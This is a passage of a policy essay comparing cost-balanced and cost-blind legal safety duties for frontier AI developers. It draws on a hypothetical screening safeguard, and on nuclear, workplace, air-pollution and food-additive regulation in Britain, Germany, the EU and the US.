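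The method fails when the reduction in risk is large. People who have already given up much of their income find each further dollar harder to spare, so a regulator can't value a large reduction by multiplying up the value of a small one. By Jones's equations, ignoring this effect alone would raise the recommended spending in his main case from 15.8 to about 21 per cent of GDP. A rougher shortcut, which also ignores the falling returns to safety spending, gives 40 per cent. A regulator could therefore use the simple formula for safeguards like A, B and C, but not to decide how much to pay for removing a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

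Shulman and Thornley apply the simple method to real proposals. They estimate that spending $400 billion over a decade on preventing pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, saving about 181,500 American lives on average. Counting only Americans, and using the lowest official value of a life and a steep discount for delay, they value the benefit at $646 billion, so the programme passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But the 0.1-point estimate is their judgement. If the true figure were 0.01, the cost would be about six times the benefit, and the verdict would depend on the disproportion factor.

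Analysts must also decide whose willingness to pay should count. The $10 million reflects what Americans will pay, and someone living on a few dollars a day could not spare $10 for safeguard A. Using the American figure for everyone is a decision to treat lives as equally valuable, which seems right but does not come from the data. HSE's checklist used £1,336,800 per death at 2003 prices, doubled for cancer. With that figure, safeguard B would fail even with a factor of 3.

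The method may also undervalue preventing extinction. It measures what people pay to avoid their own deaths while everyone else lives on. Growiec and Prettner cite an evolutionary argument that people should be more averse to a risk that strikes everyone together than to the same risk spread over separate individuals. Extinction would also leave nobody to mourn, inherit or rebuild, and a wage premium for dangerous work cannot be used to measure how much that matters to people.

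### Tiny chances of unlimited loss

Feakins and colleagues worried that the severity of an existential catastrophe would be infinite. Economists had a similar argument about climate change. In *The Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman made a very rough guess that the world had a 5 per cent chance of eventually warming by more than 10°C and a 1 per cent chance of warming by more than 20°C. He argued that such vague estimates should worry people more than precise ones would.

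Weitzman reasons that people have only a limited number of observations from which to judge how widely outcomes might vary, so they have to allow for many possible spreads, including very wide ones. Averaging over these spreads makes extreme outcomes more likely than they would be if people knew the spread, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. More observations do not solve the problem, because disasters are rare and few observations are about them. If losses also become unlimited as consumption falls towards zero, the expected loss is infinite. He called this result the dismal theorem, and it means that ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives no answer.

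Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs two strong assumptions at once, that the tail is fat enough and that people are averse enough to loss. In his simplified version, *k* measures how quickly the probability of a consumption level falls as that level approaches zero, and α measures how strongly people dislike losing consumption. The expected loss is finite only if *k* + 2 − α is greater than zero. It is finite when *k* is 1.5 and α is 2.5, and infinite when *k* is 1 and α is 3.5. Nordhaus found that past collapses in consumption did not have a fat enough tail.

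He also thought the second assumption led to absurd choices. A society with unlimited aversion to zero consumption would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even if the probability had a million zeros after the decimal point. Nordhaus preferred to treat the loss of everything as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. He also pointed out that the theorem concerns how bad the future might be, not what any policy can do. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, their severity would not affect the choice of policy.

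Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technicalities. The idea that matters most for a safety law is that analysts who leave out the worst outcomes bear the burden of proof, much as a company that refuses a safeguard does under ALARP. Under a law based on this idea, a developer could not dismiss a danger merely by calling the estimates speculative.

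The infinite loss is easier to avoid. Weitzman suggested that something like the "value of statistical civilization" might limit the damage, and the $82 quadrillion in the example does the same. A safeguard that lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in a trillion would then be worth $82,000, and with a factor of 10, the developer could refuse it if it cost more than $820,000. With such a limit, tiny probabilities justify only small expenses. But the limit is a choice, and raising it a hundredfold has the same effect as raising every probability a hundredfold.

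### Counting people who do not exist yet

The most obvious reason to raise the limit is that extinction would also prevent future generations from living. Jones tested a modest version of this idea by adding one future generation, the same size as today's population, and valuing each of its lives at twice the remaining life of an average American today. This tripled the harm and raised the recommended spending from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP. The same tripling would bring B's ratio below 1 and C's down to about 2, so with a factor of 3 the developer would have to build both.

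If the law counted enough future people, cost would become almost irrelevant. With a trillion future lives valued at $10 million each, even C would be worth about twenty times its cost, and ALARP would require nearly everything that AFAP does.

Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government should not give future people this much weight. Doing so would support extreme sacrifices, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, for minuscule reductions in risk. They argue that most voters would reject this, and that governments don't need it because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more on reducing risk than they do now. In their calculation, about 80 per cent of the American life-years saved belong to people who are already alive.

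That is a good argument about what a legislature can realistically pass. It does not address the view that the loss of the future is the main reason extinction would be worse than a disaster that killed most of humanity. On that view, $82 quadrillion omits most of the harm. Either way, a statute should specify whether future people count, since a court could hardly work that out from "reasonably practicable".

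Discounting raises the same question less obviously. HSE lets companies discount future health and safety benefits by up to 1.5 per cent a year. At that rate, a life saved in a century counts for less than a quarter of a life saved today, and one saved in five centuries for less than a thousandth. HSE considers discounting over more than fifty years problematic and advises caution when a company uses it to reject a safeguard.

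*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, because those who expect humanity to die out have less reason to invest in the future. If a regulator based its discount rate on how people behave, a more dangerous technology could make safeguards look less valuable. The regulator could avoid this by choosing a rate that doesn't depend on that behavior.

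### Who supplies the numbers

The developer would produce most of these estimates, and it could gain from low ones. In the example, if it persuaded the regulator that all the probabilities were ten times too high, it could refuse B and C and save their combined cost of $20.5 billion. It could persuade the regulator without lying, by hiring cautious-sounding experts, choosing the milder of two plausible models, or leaving out dangers that nobody has described in detail.

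Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) warn in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that fixed limits on risk might create the same incentive, encouraging companies to produce artificially low estimates. They also call current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable. For both reasons, they recommend that estimates inform decisions but not determine them. HSE and ONR already treat cost-benefit analysis this way.

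A regulator or developer can also change the result by choosing what counts as one safeguard. B fails an ordinary cost-benefit test on its own. But A and B together cost $22 billion and are worth about $90 billion, so a regulator could demand B by treating the pair as a single measure. A developer could do the reverse by adding expensive extras to a cheap safeguard and rejecting the whole package. HSE guards against such padding by refusing to count "gold plating". A frontier AI regulator would need to assess each separable safeguard on its own, or it would repeat the disagreement in *Edwards* about whether to consider one road or the whole mine.

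### Does ignoring cost avoid the problem?

A cost-blind duty removes much of this arithmetic. Nobody has to put a value on humanity, choose a disproportion factor or decide how many future people to count. The regulator needs to know only whether a safeguard reduces the risk, not by how much. Even if the estimates for B were wrong by a factor of ten, B would still reduce the risk and the developer would still have to build it. This is an advantage when estimates are as poor as they are for frontier AI.

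It can be hard to tell, though, whether a weak safeguard raises or lowers the risk. Suppose that C stores dangerous answers so that staff can study them, and that the chance of theft raises the probability of extinction by 1 in 500 million. C otherwise lowers that probability by only 1 in a billion, so it would do more harm than good and the duty would not require it. But nobody could measure either number, so a developer that would have called C too expensive under ALARP could call it counterproductive under AFAP, and the regulator would again be comparing probabilities that it could not check.

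The regulator would also have to decide which dangers are real enough to need a safeguard. People can imagine endless ways for an AI system to cause extinction, so a developer could never fulfill a duty to guard against all of them. If the law excused developers from guarding against negligible dangers, someone would have to estimate which ones were negligible. OSHA already has this problem, because it must show that a risk is significant before it sets a standard.

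A cost-blind duty therefore still needs estimates, though less precise ones. It works best for a safeguard like A, whose effect is large enough that people can be fairly confident it reduces the risk, but ALARP would require A too. The duties differ over a safeguard like B, which probably helps but costs a great deal. Under AFAP, the developer must build B unless it can show that B does not reduce the risk. Under ALARP, it may refuse if it can show that B's benefit is small enough relative to its cost. Nobody can measure that benefit, so the outcome depends on how much evidence the regulator demands.

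## Whether a duty tied to the state of the art tightens over time

A regulator that cannot measure what a safeguard is worth can more easily check whether another company already uses it. Many safety laws take this approach by tying the duty to the "state of the art", the level of safety practice or technology that the law treats as currently achievable. Supporters hope that each new safeguard will then become the minimum for everyone, so that requirements rise but never fall. This would be useful for frontier AI, because fixed technical rules could be out of date before a legislature passed them.

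### How one company's safeguard becomes the minimum

Suppose the developer in the example builds its screening system while four competitors with similar models have nothing comparable. Before then, any of the five could have told the regulator that nobody knew how to screen biology questions without making a model useless to vaccine researchers. The first working system shows that it can be done. Inspectors can test it, count the attacks it stops and the researchers it wrongly blocks, and ask the other four companies why they have not built one. Under a duty that ignores cost, those companies cannot justify the omission by saying that a system costs $200 million a year. They have to build their own, and any company that enters the market later has to start with one.

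After that, developers can't easily abandon the safeguard. If the first developer wants to drop its screening after two years, it has to explain why screening is no longer possible, and its own records will be the best evidence against it. The duty has tightened without the legislature amending the law or the regulator inventing a safeguard.

However, stricter safeguards do not guarantee a lower risk, because models can also become more dangerous. In the example, screening cuts the annual chance of an epidemic from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. If next year's model is four times as dangerous, the same screening leaves a chance of 1 in 5,000, which is twice the risk from the old model without screening. The public would be less safe even though all five developers matched the state of the art. Nuclear regulators have less of this problem because reactors do not become more capable every few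 months.

### Kalkar and the three levels of German law

Germany has the fullest model of a duty that changes as knowledge advances. Its Atomic Energy Act allows officials to license a nuclear plant only if the operator takes "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". In 1972 officials granted the first partial permit for a plutonium-producing fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. An appeals court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology. It referred the question to Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld the Act in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978).

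They described three ways for a law to refer to technical progress. The least demanding is to require "generally recognized technical rules". Officials then only need to find out what most practising engineers think, but the majority tends to lag behind the technology. A law can instead require the state of the art, or state of technology, which may include methods that most engineers have not yet accepted or confirmed in practice. This is harder for officials and courts, who have to settle technical disputes themselves. The Atomic Energy Act goes further by adding scientific knowledge, so an operator must take whatever precautions are necessary according to the latest science. If engineers cannot yet build them, officials must refuse the licence, because the required precautions are not limited to what is currently feasible.

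The difference is large for a frontier model. If most developers block dangerous keywords and one has built a more effective screening system, a law based on recognised rules would require the keyword filter, while a law based on the state of technology would probably require the screening system. If research also shows that determined users can get past both, a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act would prohibit release until somebody had invented a protection that scientists considered adequate. That is much stricter than the narrow version of AFAP, which requires only safeguards that already exist.

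The judges also defended the Act's vague wording. They reasoned that rigid rules would hold back both technology and safety, whereas open wording let officials keep adjusting their requirements, which gave citizens a "dynamic protection" of their rights. The more serious the potential harm, the lower the acceptable probability of an accident had to be.

But the judges did not require certainty, since that would rule out almost any use of technology. They held that once practical reason can exclude a danger, the remaining doubt comes from the limits of human knowledge, and all citizens have to bear it. The legal scholar Kersten (2012) explains in *A Farewell to Residual Risk?* that the court distinguishes unacceptable risks, which the state must prevent, from "inescapable residual risks", which people must tolerate.

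In 2010 the court applied the same approach to a complaint about experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The complainant feared that particle collisions would create black holes that could destroy the Earth. Kersten reports that the judges held that current science must completely rule out a disaster of "apocalyptic magnitude". They still rejected the complaint, because the complainant had not given a coherent account of how the disaster could happen.

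AI researchers disagree about whether a much more capable model would stay under human control, whereas physicists broadly agreed about the black holes. An official applying the German test to such a model could refuse the licence because science had not ruled out disaster, or could decide that the danger was speculative and classify it as residual risk that everyone must bear. The Act's wording supports either decision, so an AI law that borrowed it would also have to specify whether scientific doubt counts for or against the developer. Under Miotti's proposed burden of proof, it would count against the developer.

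Germany's experience with nuclear power also shows that a duty of this kind can tighten without any change in the danger. In 2010 parliament let nuclear plants produce more electricity than an earlier phase-out law had allowed. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan the following March, it closed eight plants immediately and set shutdown dates for the rest. Kersten reports that the government's ethics commission thought the risks of nuclear power had not changed but people's perception of them had, partly because the accident had happened in a country as technically advanced as Japan. A serious AI accident that people survived could have the same effect.

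### When the state of the art is whatever companies already do

The EU's AI Act uses a weaker version of the idea, requiring providers of high-risk systems to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". In German terms, this phrase combines the name of the middle level, "state of the art", with a condition from the least demanding level, general recognition. Under the Commission's original proposal, harmonised technical standards would reflect this state of the art. The Commission then asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards that did so.

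Critics have rightly called that request circular. Providers look to the standard to learn the state of the art, while the committee that writes the standard looks to what providers do. Since most committee members come from the industry, they could write its current practice into the standard. The duty will tighten over time only if someone outside both groups can identify a better safeguard and insist on it.

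The link is even weaker for frontier models. Article 55 refers to the state of the art in its requirement to test models, but not in its requirement to mitigate risks. A developer might therefore have to use the latest testing methods but not the latest safeguards.

Companies can also stop the duty from tightening by hiding what they can do. A developer that publishes a working screening system raises the minimum for itself as well as for its competitors, and may be unable to drop the system later, so it may prefer to leave a promising safeguard in the laboratory. The noise case *Baker v Quantum Clothing* illustrates the incentive. The trial judge expected two large firms that understood the danger better than most to protect their workers years before other employers had to. That was fair to the workers, but a cautious lawyer might conclude that a company can reduce its liability by learning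 less about the dangers.

On the other hand, a developer that has paid for screening would like its competitors to pay for it too. It gains by publicizing its system if the system is cheap for it to run and expensive for others to copy. But some secrecy is legitimate, because a detailed description of a screening system helps people evade it. A legislature could address both kinds of secrecy by requiring developers to describe their safeguards to the regulator in confidence. Inspectors could then demand equivalent protection from other companies without publishing the details.

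The duty can also loosen over time if the leading companies all become less careful. This can happen without any agreement between them, if each notices that the others have relaxed. Google's announcement in January 2023 that it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it accepted is an early example, although the company has since published a safety framework. If a law had defined the state of the art by what leading companies did, their competition could have lowered the legal minimum as well. A law based on what was possible, or on what scientists considered necessary, would be harder to weaken in this way, because a safeguard remains possible even after every company has stopped using it.

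### Competitor clauses and marginal risk

Some developers' own policies allow them to relax their safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 framework let the company reduce its safeguards against a dangerous capability if another developer released a model with that capability but without comparable protection. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened and judge that reducing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also had to announce the reduction and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

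In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and to urge the US government to regulate. Anthropic has since replaced that policy. Under California's law, a developer that used such a clause would be following its framework.

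Both clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds relative to a chosen baseline, such as the models already on the market. The idea is sensible, since a screening system that blocks pathogen advice may do little good if anyone can get the same advice elsewhere. But the choice of baseline can completely change what a cost-balanced duty requires.

In the example, screening saves five lives a year and costs four times its benefit. Suppose a rival then releases an equally capable model with no screening, and nine out of ten people whom the developer's system would have stopped use the rival's model instead. The developer's screening now saves half a life a year, worth $5 million, and costs forty times its benefit. With a disproportion factor of ten, ALARP would require the screening before the rival's release but not after.

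The rival could do the same calculation and point to the developer's unscreened model. Each company would be right that screening only its own model would achieve little. If both screened, attackers could not switch from one model to the other, and each company's screening would work much better. By considering each company separately, the regulator would excuse both from a safeguard worth adopting together.

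The baseline can also rise over time. If each new model is allowed to add 10 per cent to the risk from the models that came before it, ten releases can raise the risk to about 2.6 times its starting level, even though no single company has done anything that looks reckless.

A law could prevent this by requiring each developer to assess its safeguards as if its competitors had equivalent ones. The developer would then have to build the screening whatever the rival did, and could not use the rival's carelessness as an excuse for its own. This would sometimes waste money. If the rival had released its model's weights for anyone to download, nobody could recall them, and the developer might spend $200 million a year to save almost no one. AFAP has the same drawback, because it would also require the screening if it reduced the risk only slightly.

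### Cost-balanced duties tighten too

ALARP also tightens over time, mainly through what British regulators call good practice. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases and the use of good practice* (2003) defines this as the standards HSE has recognised as satisfying the law. Inspectors treat current good practice as a minimum and do not normally accept less. When a code becomes stricter, the owner of an existing plant must check whether the plant can meet it and make any improvement that is reasonably practicable.

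A duty tied to the state of the art loosens much less often than it tightens. In since-withdrawn guidance on hazardous installations, HSE told inspectors to expect loosening only in exceptional cases, such as when a substance proved far less toxic than people had thought. It also told them to expect companies to adopt new technology unless they could show "unequivocally" that the cost was grossly disproportionate.

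The standard of good practice can also rise because a safeguard becomes cheaper. The developer's third screening system would cost sixteen times its benefit, so the developer can refuse it if the duty requires spending only up to ten times the benefit. If the prices of computing and reviewers halved, the ratio would fall to eight and the developer would have to build the system. It could still refuse a fourth system, which would cost sixteen times its benefit even at the lower prices.

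Unlike a duty based on common practice, a duty based on this calculation also tightens when models become more dangerous. At the original prices, if a model were four times as dangerous, every system's benefit would be four times as large. The fourth system would then cost eight times its benefit and the fifth sixteen times, so the developer would have to build four systems instead of two, even if no competitor had more than one. The duty tightens this way only if somebody notices the increase in danger and can estimate it.

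British regulators put some limits on how far the duty tightens. ONR asks for good practice rather than best practice, so one company's unusually good safeguard does not automatically bind the rest, though it might under AFAP. The owner of an old plant does not always have to add everything a new plant needs. ONR also accepts that a company building a series of identical reactors can usually treat the last one as a template, without reopening settled arguments, if the overall risk is low. Frontier developers could seldom rely on that, because each new model is supposed to do things the last one could not.

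### How Britain's nuclear targets fell

The British government now believes that this ratchet has gone too far in the nuclear industry. In 2025 it asked the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, to examine why nuclear projects had become so slow and expensive. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* concluded that ALARP "sometimes functions as a ratchet", requiring ever lower risks even when the benefits are negligible or the costs disproportionate.

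Their clearest example is the target for the public's exposure to radiation from a nuclear site in normal operation, which was 0.02 millisieverts (mSv) a year. HSE regards a 1 in a million annual risk of death as broadly acceptable for a member of the public. Radiation experts assume that each sievert raises a person's chance of fatal cancer by 5 percentage points, and that smaller doses raise it in proportion. Dividing the acceptable risk by the risk per sievert gives 0.02 mSv. A transatlantic flight exposes a passenger to about four times as much, and the legal limit for the public is 1 mSv a year.

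Inspectors were supposed to use the target to decide when to stop asking for more, but according to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, both inspectors and companies treated it as something to achieve. Regulators had also lowered their dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although ONR acknowledges that estimates of the risk had not changed significantly.

The standard for good practice rose in a similar way, because the newest plant often set expectations for the next. When Hitachi-GE applied to build a boiling water reactor in Britain, some inspectors objected to the position of its spent fuel pool. They cited a rule from Sizewell B, a different type of reactor, that workers could lift fuel no higher than 30 centimetres. One alternative would have needed a structure 230 metres long and a redesign of the entire site. The regulator eventually accepted the original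 design, after an argument that took a great deal of time and money. The same project added expensive air filters that reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce blames companies as well as regulators, because a company often installs another safeguard when that seems easier than arguing that it is unnecessary. When the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, did argue for lighter earthquake protection in a new building, it saved about £94 million and nine months. A legal right to refuse disproportionate safeguards is of limited use to a company that is reluctant to use it. Frontier developers have much more money and may be less deferential, so the same pressure to add safeguards might not develop.

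### The attempt to reverse them

Fingleton's taskforce wanted the government, not regulators, to define tolerable risk. It also wanted to replace gross disproportion with a broader test of what is "proportionate". That test would take account of the hazard, the likelihood and scale of harm, the cost, and whether a safeguard might prevent a desirable activity. The law firm Burges Salmon connects the proposal with Lord Mance's "unjustified gloss" remark in *Baker*.

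In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), ministers accepted that the industry had come to interpret tolerable risk too cautiously. They compared the 0.02 mSv target with the 2.6 mSv that an average person in Britain receives each year from all sources. They appointed an expert panel to define the terms, but did not change the legal dose limits or the scientific model. They were more cautious than the taskforce about gross disproportion, promising to define the phrase in legislation and to maintain the existing level of protection. They hoped to finish by the end of 2026. They also planned to let ONR consider climate, economic growth and national security, which would allow it to count some of the benefits people lose when a project is late.

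The reversal has been slow. The King's Speech in May 2026 announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill, but 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026) notes that the speech gave very little information about the bill's contents. In *Nuclear Power*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, the minister Shanks (2026) promised only to introduce the bill when parliamentary time allowed. In September, Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported that the think tank Centre for British Progress had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some definitions of risk were more than 90 days late. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the deadline for the whole programme.

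The regulator has gone further on its own. In July, ONR (2026) proposed raising the public dose figure from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year. It also proposed to stop calling the figure a target and to tell inspectors not to seek further improvements below it. By the conversion that produced the old figure, 0.1 mSv corresponds to a 1 in 200,000 annual risk of death, five times the old risk. For some accidents, the equivalent figure for people off the site would rise from 0.01 to 0.1 mSv. ONR planned to publish a final version by the end of 2026, after hearing from the government's expert panel.

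ONR explained that it had considered likely doses around nuclear sites, how accurately people can measure them, and the performance of existing and modern plants. As with the 2006 reduction, officials changed their view of what it was sensible to ask for and did not rely on new evidence about how much harm radiation does.

The United States is questioning the science as well. Its radiation rules use a principle similar to ALARP, called "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which also allows for economic and social factors. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider both ALARA and the assumption that even tiny doses carry some risk. If a safe threshold exists, reducing doses below it achieves nothing, so there is no argument for the ratchet at those levels. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce notes that some critics believe in such a threshold, but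 that British and international radiation experts still support the existing assumption as the best tool available. Britain is therefore trying to relax its targets while keeping the theory of harm behind them.

### Is caution a mistake when failure is catastrophic?

Some lawyers and academics reject the idea that Britain's nuclear regulators have been too careful. In *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), barristers at 39 Essex Chambers accept that the present system is complex and causes delay. But they argue that where a failure could be catastrophic, caution is "not an incidental feature but a foundational principle", and that describing it as inefficiency changes the baseline for judging what is proportionate. They also worry that ministers' enthusiasm for new power stations will put pressure on a regulator that is supposed to be independent. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military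 Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue that the reforms rest on assumption instead of evidence and play down safety risks.

These critics and the taskforce are partly discussing different dangers. The taskforce is most persuasive about routine doses, which are small, measurable and easy to compare with natural radiation. The barristers are concerned with accidents, where a regulator cannot learn from everyday measurements whether it has asked for too much. The taskforce accepts that some nuclear targets reflect the potential for large accidents, though it wants regulators to review all of them.

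Catastrophic AI risk is much more like the accident than the routine dose. There is no equivalent of natural background radiation to compare with a 1 in 20,000 chance of an epidemic. So the British reforms are weak evidence that a ratchet would make frontier AI regulation too strict, but better evidence that a mistaken standard can last a long time. After Britain lowered its dose targets, it took twenty years for ONR to propose raising some of them, even though anyone could compare the public target with the dose from a flight. An AI regulator that set its minimum too high or too low would have no such comparison to help it notice the mistake.

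## Whether a cost-blind duty stops the activity or goes unenforced

For twenty years, Britain's nuclear inspectors applied a dose target that the government now considers too strict. But critics of cost-blind duties predict that when enforcing a duty literally would close an industry, officials will more often avoid enforcing it, leaving the public with less protection than a milder rule would have given.

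In the screening example, suppose the law counts abandoning the model as "possible". A regulator who applied the law literally would then have to ban every frontier model. If the regulator won't do that and never opens a case, a developer that cares only about the law has no reason to build the screening system. Under ALARP with a disproportion factor of ten, the regulator could have required the screening, and halved the risk of an epidemic, without threatening to shut down any developer.

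### How strict rules could mean fewer rules

The policy analyst John Mendeloff first made this argument in a 1981 article, *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?*, and later in a 1988 book, *The dilemma of toxic substance regulation*, drawing mainly on the record of OSHA, the American workplace regulator. By overregulation he usually means setting a limit so strict that the last part of the improvement costs more than it is worth. Underregulation means failing to act where the benefits would exceed the costs. An agency can do both at once by controlling a few chemicals very tightly and most others hardly at all.

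Mendeloff thought OSHA was probably doing this. He cited estimates that its arsenic standard cost $20.2 million for each cancer death it prevented, and its benzene standard $18.9 million. Studies of dangerous jobs at the time valued a worker's life at between $200,000 and $5 million. Meanwhile, OSHA had issued rules on only 23 health hazards and had not acted on more than thirty limits recommended by the federal institute that advises it. *Reorienting OSHA* (1989) later counted about 300 chemicals for which OSHA had no limit or a weaker one than industrial hygienists recommended.

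Mendeloff suggests several ways strictness could have kept the number of rules down. A very strict rule needs more evidence to survive in court, so it takes more time and staff. Companies are also more likely to challenge it. Industry had challenged every major OSHA rule in court except the one on the chemical acrylonitrile, which was less strict than was technically feasible. Politicians may also lose patience as the total cost grows. Mendeloff thought that many people who would accept spending $1 billion a year to prevent 100 cancers would object to spending $100 billion to prevent 10,000, although the cost per cancer prevented is the same.

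The loss could be large. Suppose five chemicals each kill 100 workers a year, and deaths fall in proportion to exposure. An agency that cuts exposure to one chemical by 95 per cent saves 95 lives a year. If it could use the same staff to cut exposure to all five by 50 per cent, it would save 250.

But Mendeloff admitted that he had a "much weaker empirical case" than a logical one for the claim that strictness had led to deaths. He also blamed a shortage of good staff, the difficulty of starting a new agency, and officials' wish to wait for better data. In *Workplace Regulation*, Bingham lists obstacles including administrations opposed to regulation, well-financed industry resistance and long court cases. Bingham had run OSHA under President Carter, so this is partly a defence of her own record, but most of these obstacles would also have slowed milder rules.

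OSHA then tried something close to Mendeloff's remedy. In 1989 it set or tightened limits for several hundred substances in a single rule, mostly at levels that hygienists already recommended. A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in 1992 because OSHA had not shown, for each substance, that the risk was significant and the limit was feasible. An agency that must prove its case for each chemical will therefore be slow even when it sets less strict limits.

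The law professor John Dwyer put more of the blame on legislators. In *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990), he argued that some safety laws are "more symbolic than functional". Legislators win credit for refusing to trade lives for money, but the agency then finds that it cannot do what they promised, so it delays or quietly softens the law. Dwyer also thought such laws polarise debate, because nobody can openly propose a compromise that the law appears to forbid. His main example was section 112 of the Clean Air Act.

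### Seven pollutants in two decades

Section 112, which Congress added to the Clean Air Act in 1970, dealt with hazardous air pollutants such as asbestos and benzene. Once the EPA listed a pollutant, it had 180 days to propose emission limits and another 180 to make them final. The limits had to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety", and the section did not mention cost.

Over the next eighteen years the EPA listed eight pollutants and set limits for seven, and those limits covered only some of the sources, according to *State of New Jersey v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2008), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. The EPA never set limits for the eighth, coke oven emissions. *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992) also counts seven pollutants with limits in the two decades before Congress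 rewrote the section in 1990.

By 1985 the EPA had set limits for only five pollutants of any kind. That is not necessarily a failure, because the Senate committee that drafted the section expected it to cover "a limited number of pollutants" and named four candidates. But the EPA's own list, drawn up in 1977, had 37 priority pollutants, many of which caused cancer in animals or in exposed workers. Estimates of the cancers associated with them ranged from several hundred to several thousand a year.

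Graham's *The Failure of Agency-Forcing* attributes the EPA's delay in listing pollutants to the consequences of listing them. The EPA assumed that no dose of a carcinogen was completely safe, so an ample margin of safety might mean zero emissions, which might mean closing the plants. Citizens could sue if the agency missed its deadlines. To take a pollutant off the list, the EPA had to find that it was "clearly" not hazardous, which is almost impossible to show for a suspected carcinogen. So the EPA's only real choice was whether to list a pollutant at all.

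The EPA therefore studied each candidate at great length. Staff took one or two years to draft a health assessment, and a scientific board took another three to six months to review it. By June 1983 the agency had started assessments for 19 of the 37 priority pollutants, and the board had approved two. Graham, whose research the EPA helped to fund, points out that this section of the law had worked badly under all five EPA heads, who differed in party and in their commitment to the environment. That is good evidence that the law's design was at fault, as well as the people running it.

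Some environmental groups drew a similar conclusion. By 1986, according to *The Trial of Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation*, they were offering to accept less strict limits, based on the best available technology, if the EPA would list many more pollutants.

The EPA also avoided the literal duty for the pollutants it did regulate. It rejected a ban on asbestos emissions because of the economic consequences and the difficulty of enforcement. For vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, it required the best available controls. The Environmental Defense Fund sued, and the EPA agreed to adopt zero emissions as a goal, but it never tightened the rule. By 1987, officials had spent seventeen years unsure whether the law required them to close factories. That year the D.C. Circuit held that "safe" did not mean free of risk, and that the EPA could consider cost once it had found a safe level on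 health grounds alone.

This history still offers some support for strict duties. The EPA issued its first three sets of limits, for asbestos, beryllium and mercury, only after the Environmental Defense Fund obtained a court order. Once the EPA listed a pollutant, outsiders could use the rigid duty to force it to act, and a vaguer law might have led to even less action. The EPA avoided the duty mainly because it could decide when the duty began.

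### The Delaney Clause and trivial risks

American food law contains an even blunter rule. In 1958 Congress required proof that a food additive was safe before companies could use it. The law's Delaney Clause provides that no additive is safe if it is "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal", with no exception for tiny risks. As laboratories learned to detect smaller traces and tested more chemicals on animals, the clause came to cover risks that hardly anyone worried about. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit applied a similar clause for colourings to a dye whose estimated lifetime cancer risk was 1 in 19 billion.

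The Delaney Clause also covered some pesticides, because the law treated residues that became concentrated in processed food as additives. The EPA had approved four pesticides, benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin, before there was evidence that they caused cancer. In 1988 it found that they did, but kept the approvals because it considered the risk "de minimis", or too small to matter. A federal appeals court later held this exception unlawful, according to Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the case, *Les v. Reilly* (1992).

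After the ruling, the EPA faced the loss of many more pesticide uses. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause, and no one in the House of Representatives voted against the change. The new test requires "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result".

The clause still applies to other additives, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not always enforced it promptly. The FDA banned the dye Red No. 3 from cosmetics in 1990 because the dye caused cancer in rats. It did not ban the dye from food until 2025, after consumer groups had petitioned for it to do so, and even then it said that the way the dye causes cancer in rats does not occur in people.

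Literal enforcement of the Delaney Clause did not always make food safer. The clause could keep a new pesticide with a tiny risk off the market while farmers kept using older, more dangerous products. The National Academy of Sciences called this effect the "Delaney paradox" in a 1987 report. A cost-blind duty that covered only new AI models could have the same effect if it blocked a well-protected model and left users with an older one that had weaker safeguards.

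The Delaney Clause constrained officials more than section 112 did, partly because a company could not use a new additive until the government approved it, whereas a factory could emit a pollutant until the EPA regulated it. Delay therefore kept new additives off the market but let emissions continue. The EPA and the FDA had much more room to stall over products they had already approved.

### How device makers redefined "possible"

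The European Commission insisted that medical device makers reduce risk as far as possible whatever the cost, and no wave of closures followed. BONEZONE's *How Far is "Possible" for Risk Management?*, an article by a consultant and a lawyer in an orthopaedics trade magazine, reports that the Commission rejected every objection from manufacturers, certifiers and the committee behind the device standard. The article gives the example of implants that contain collagen from cattle. Manufacturers could use herds free of BSE, or "mad cow disease", but the duty, taken literally, would require them to switch to species that cannot catch such diseases, whatever the cost.

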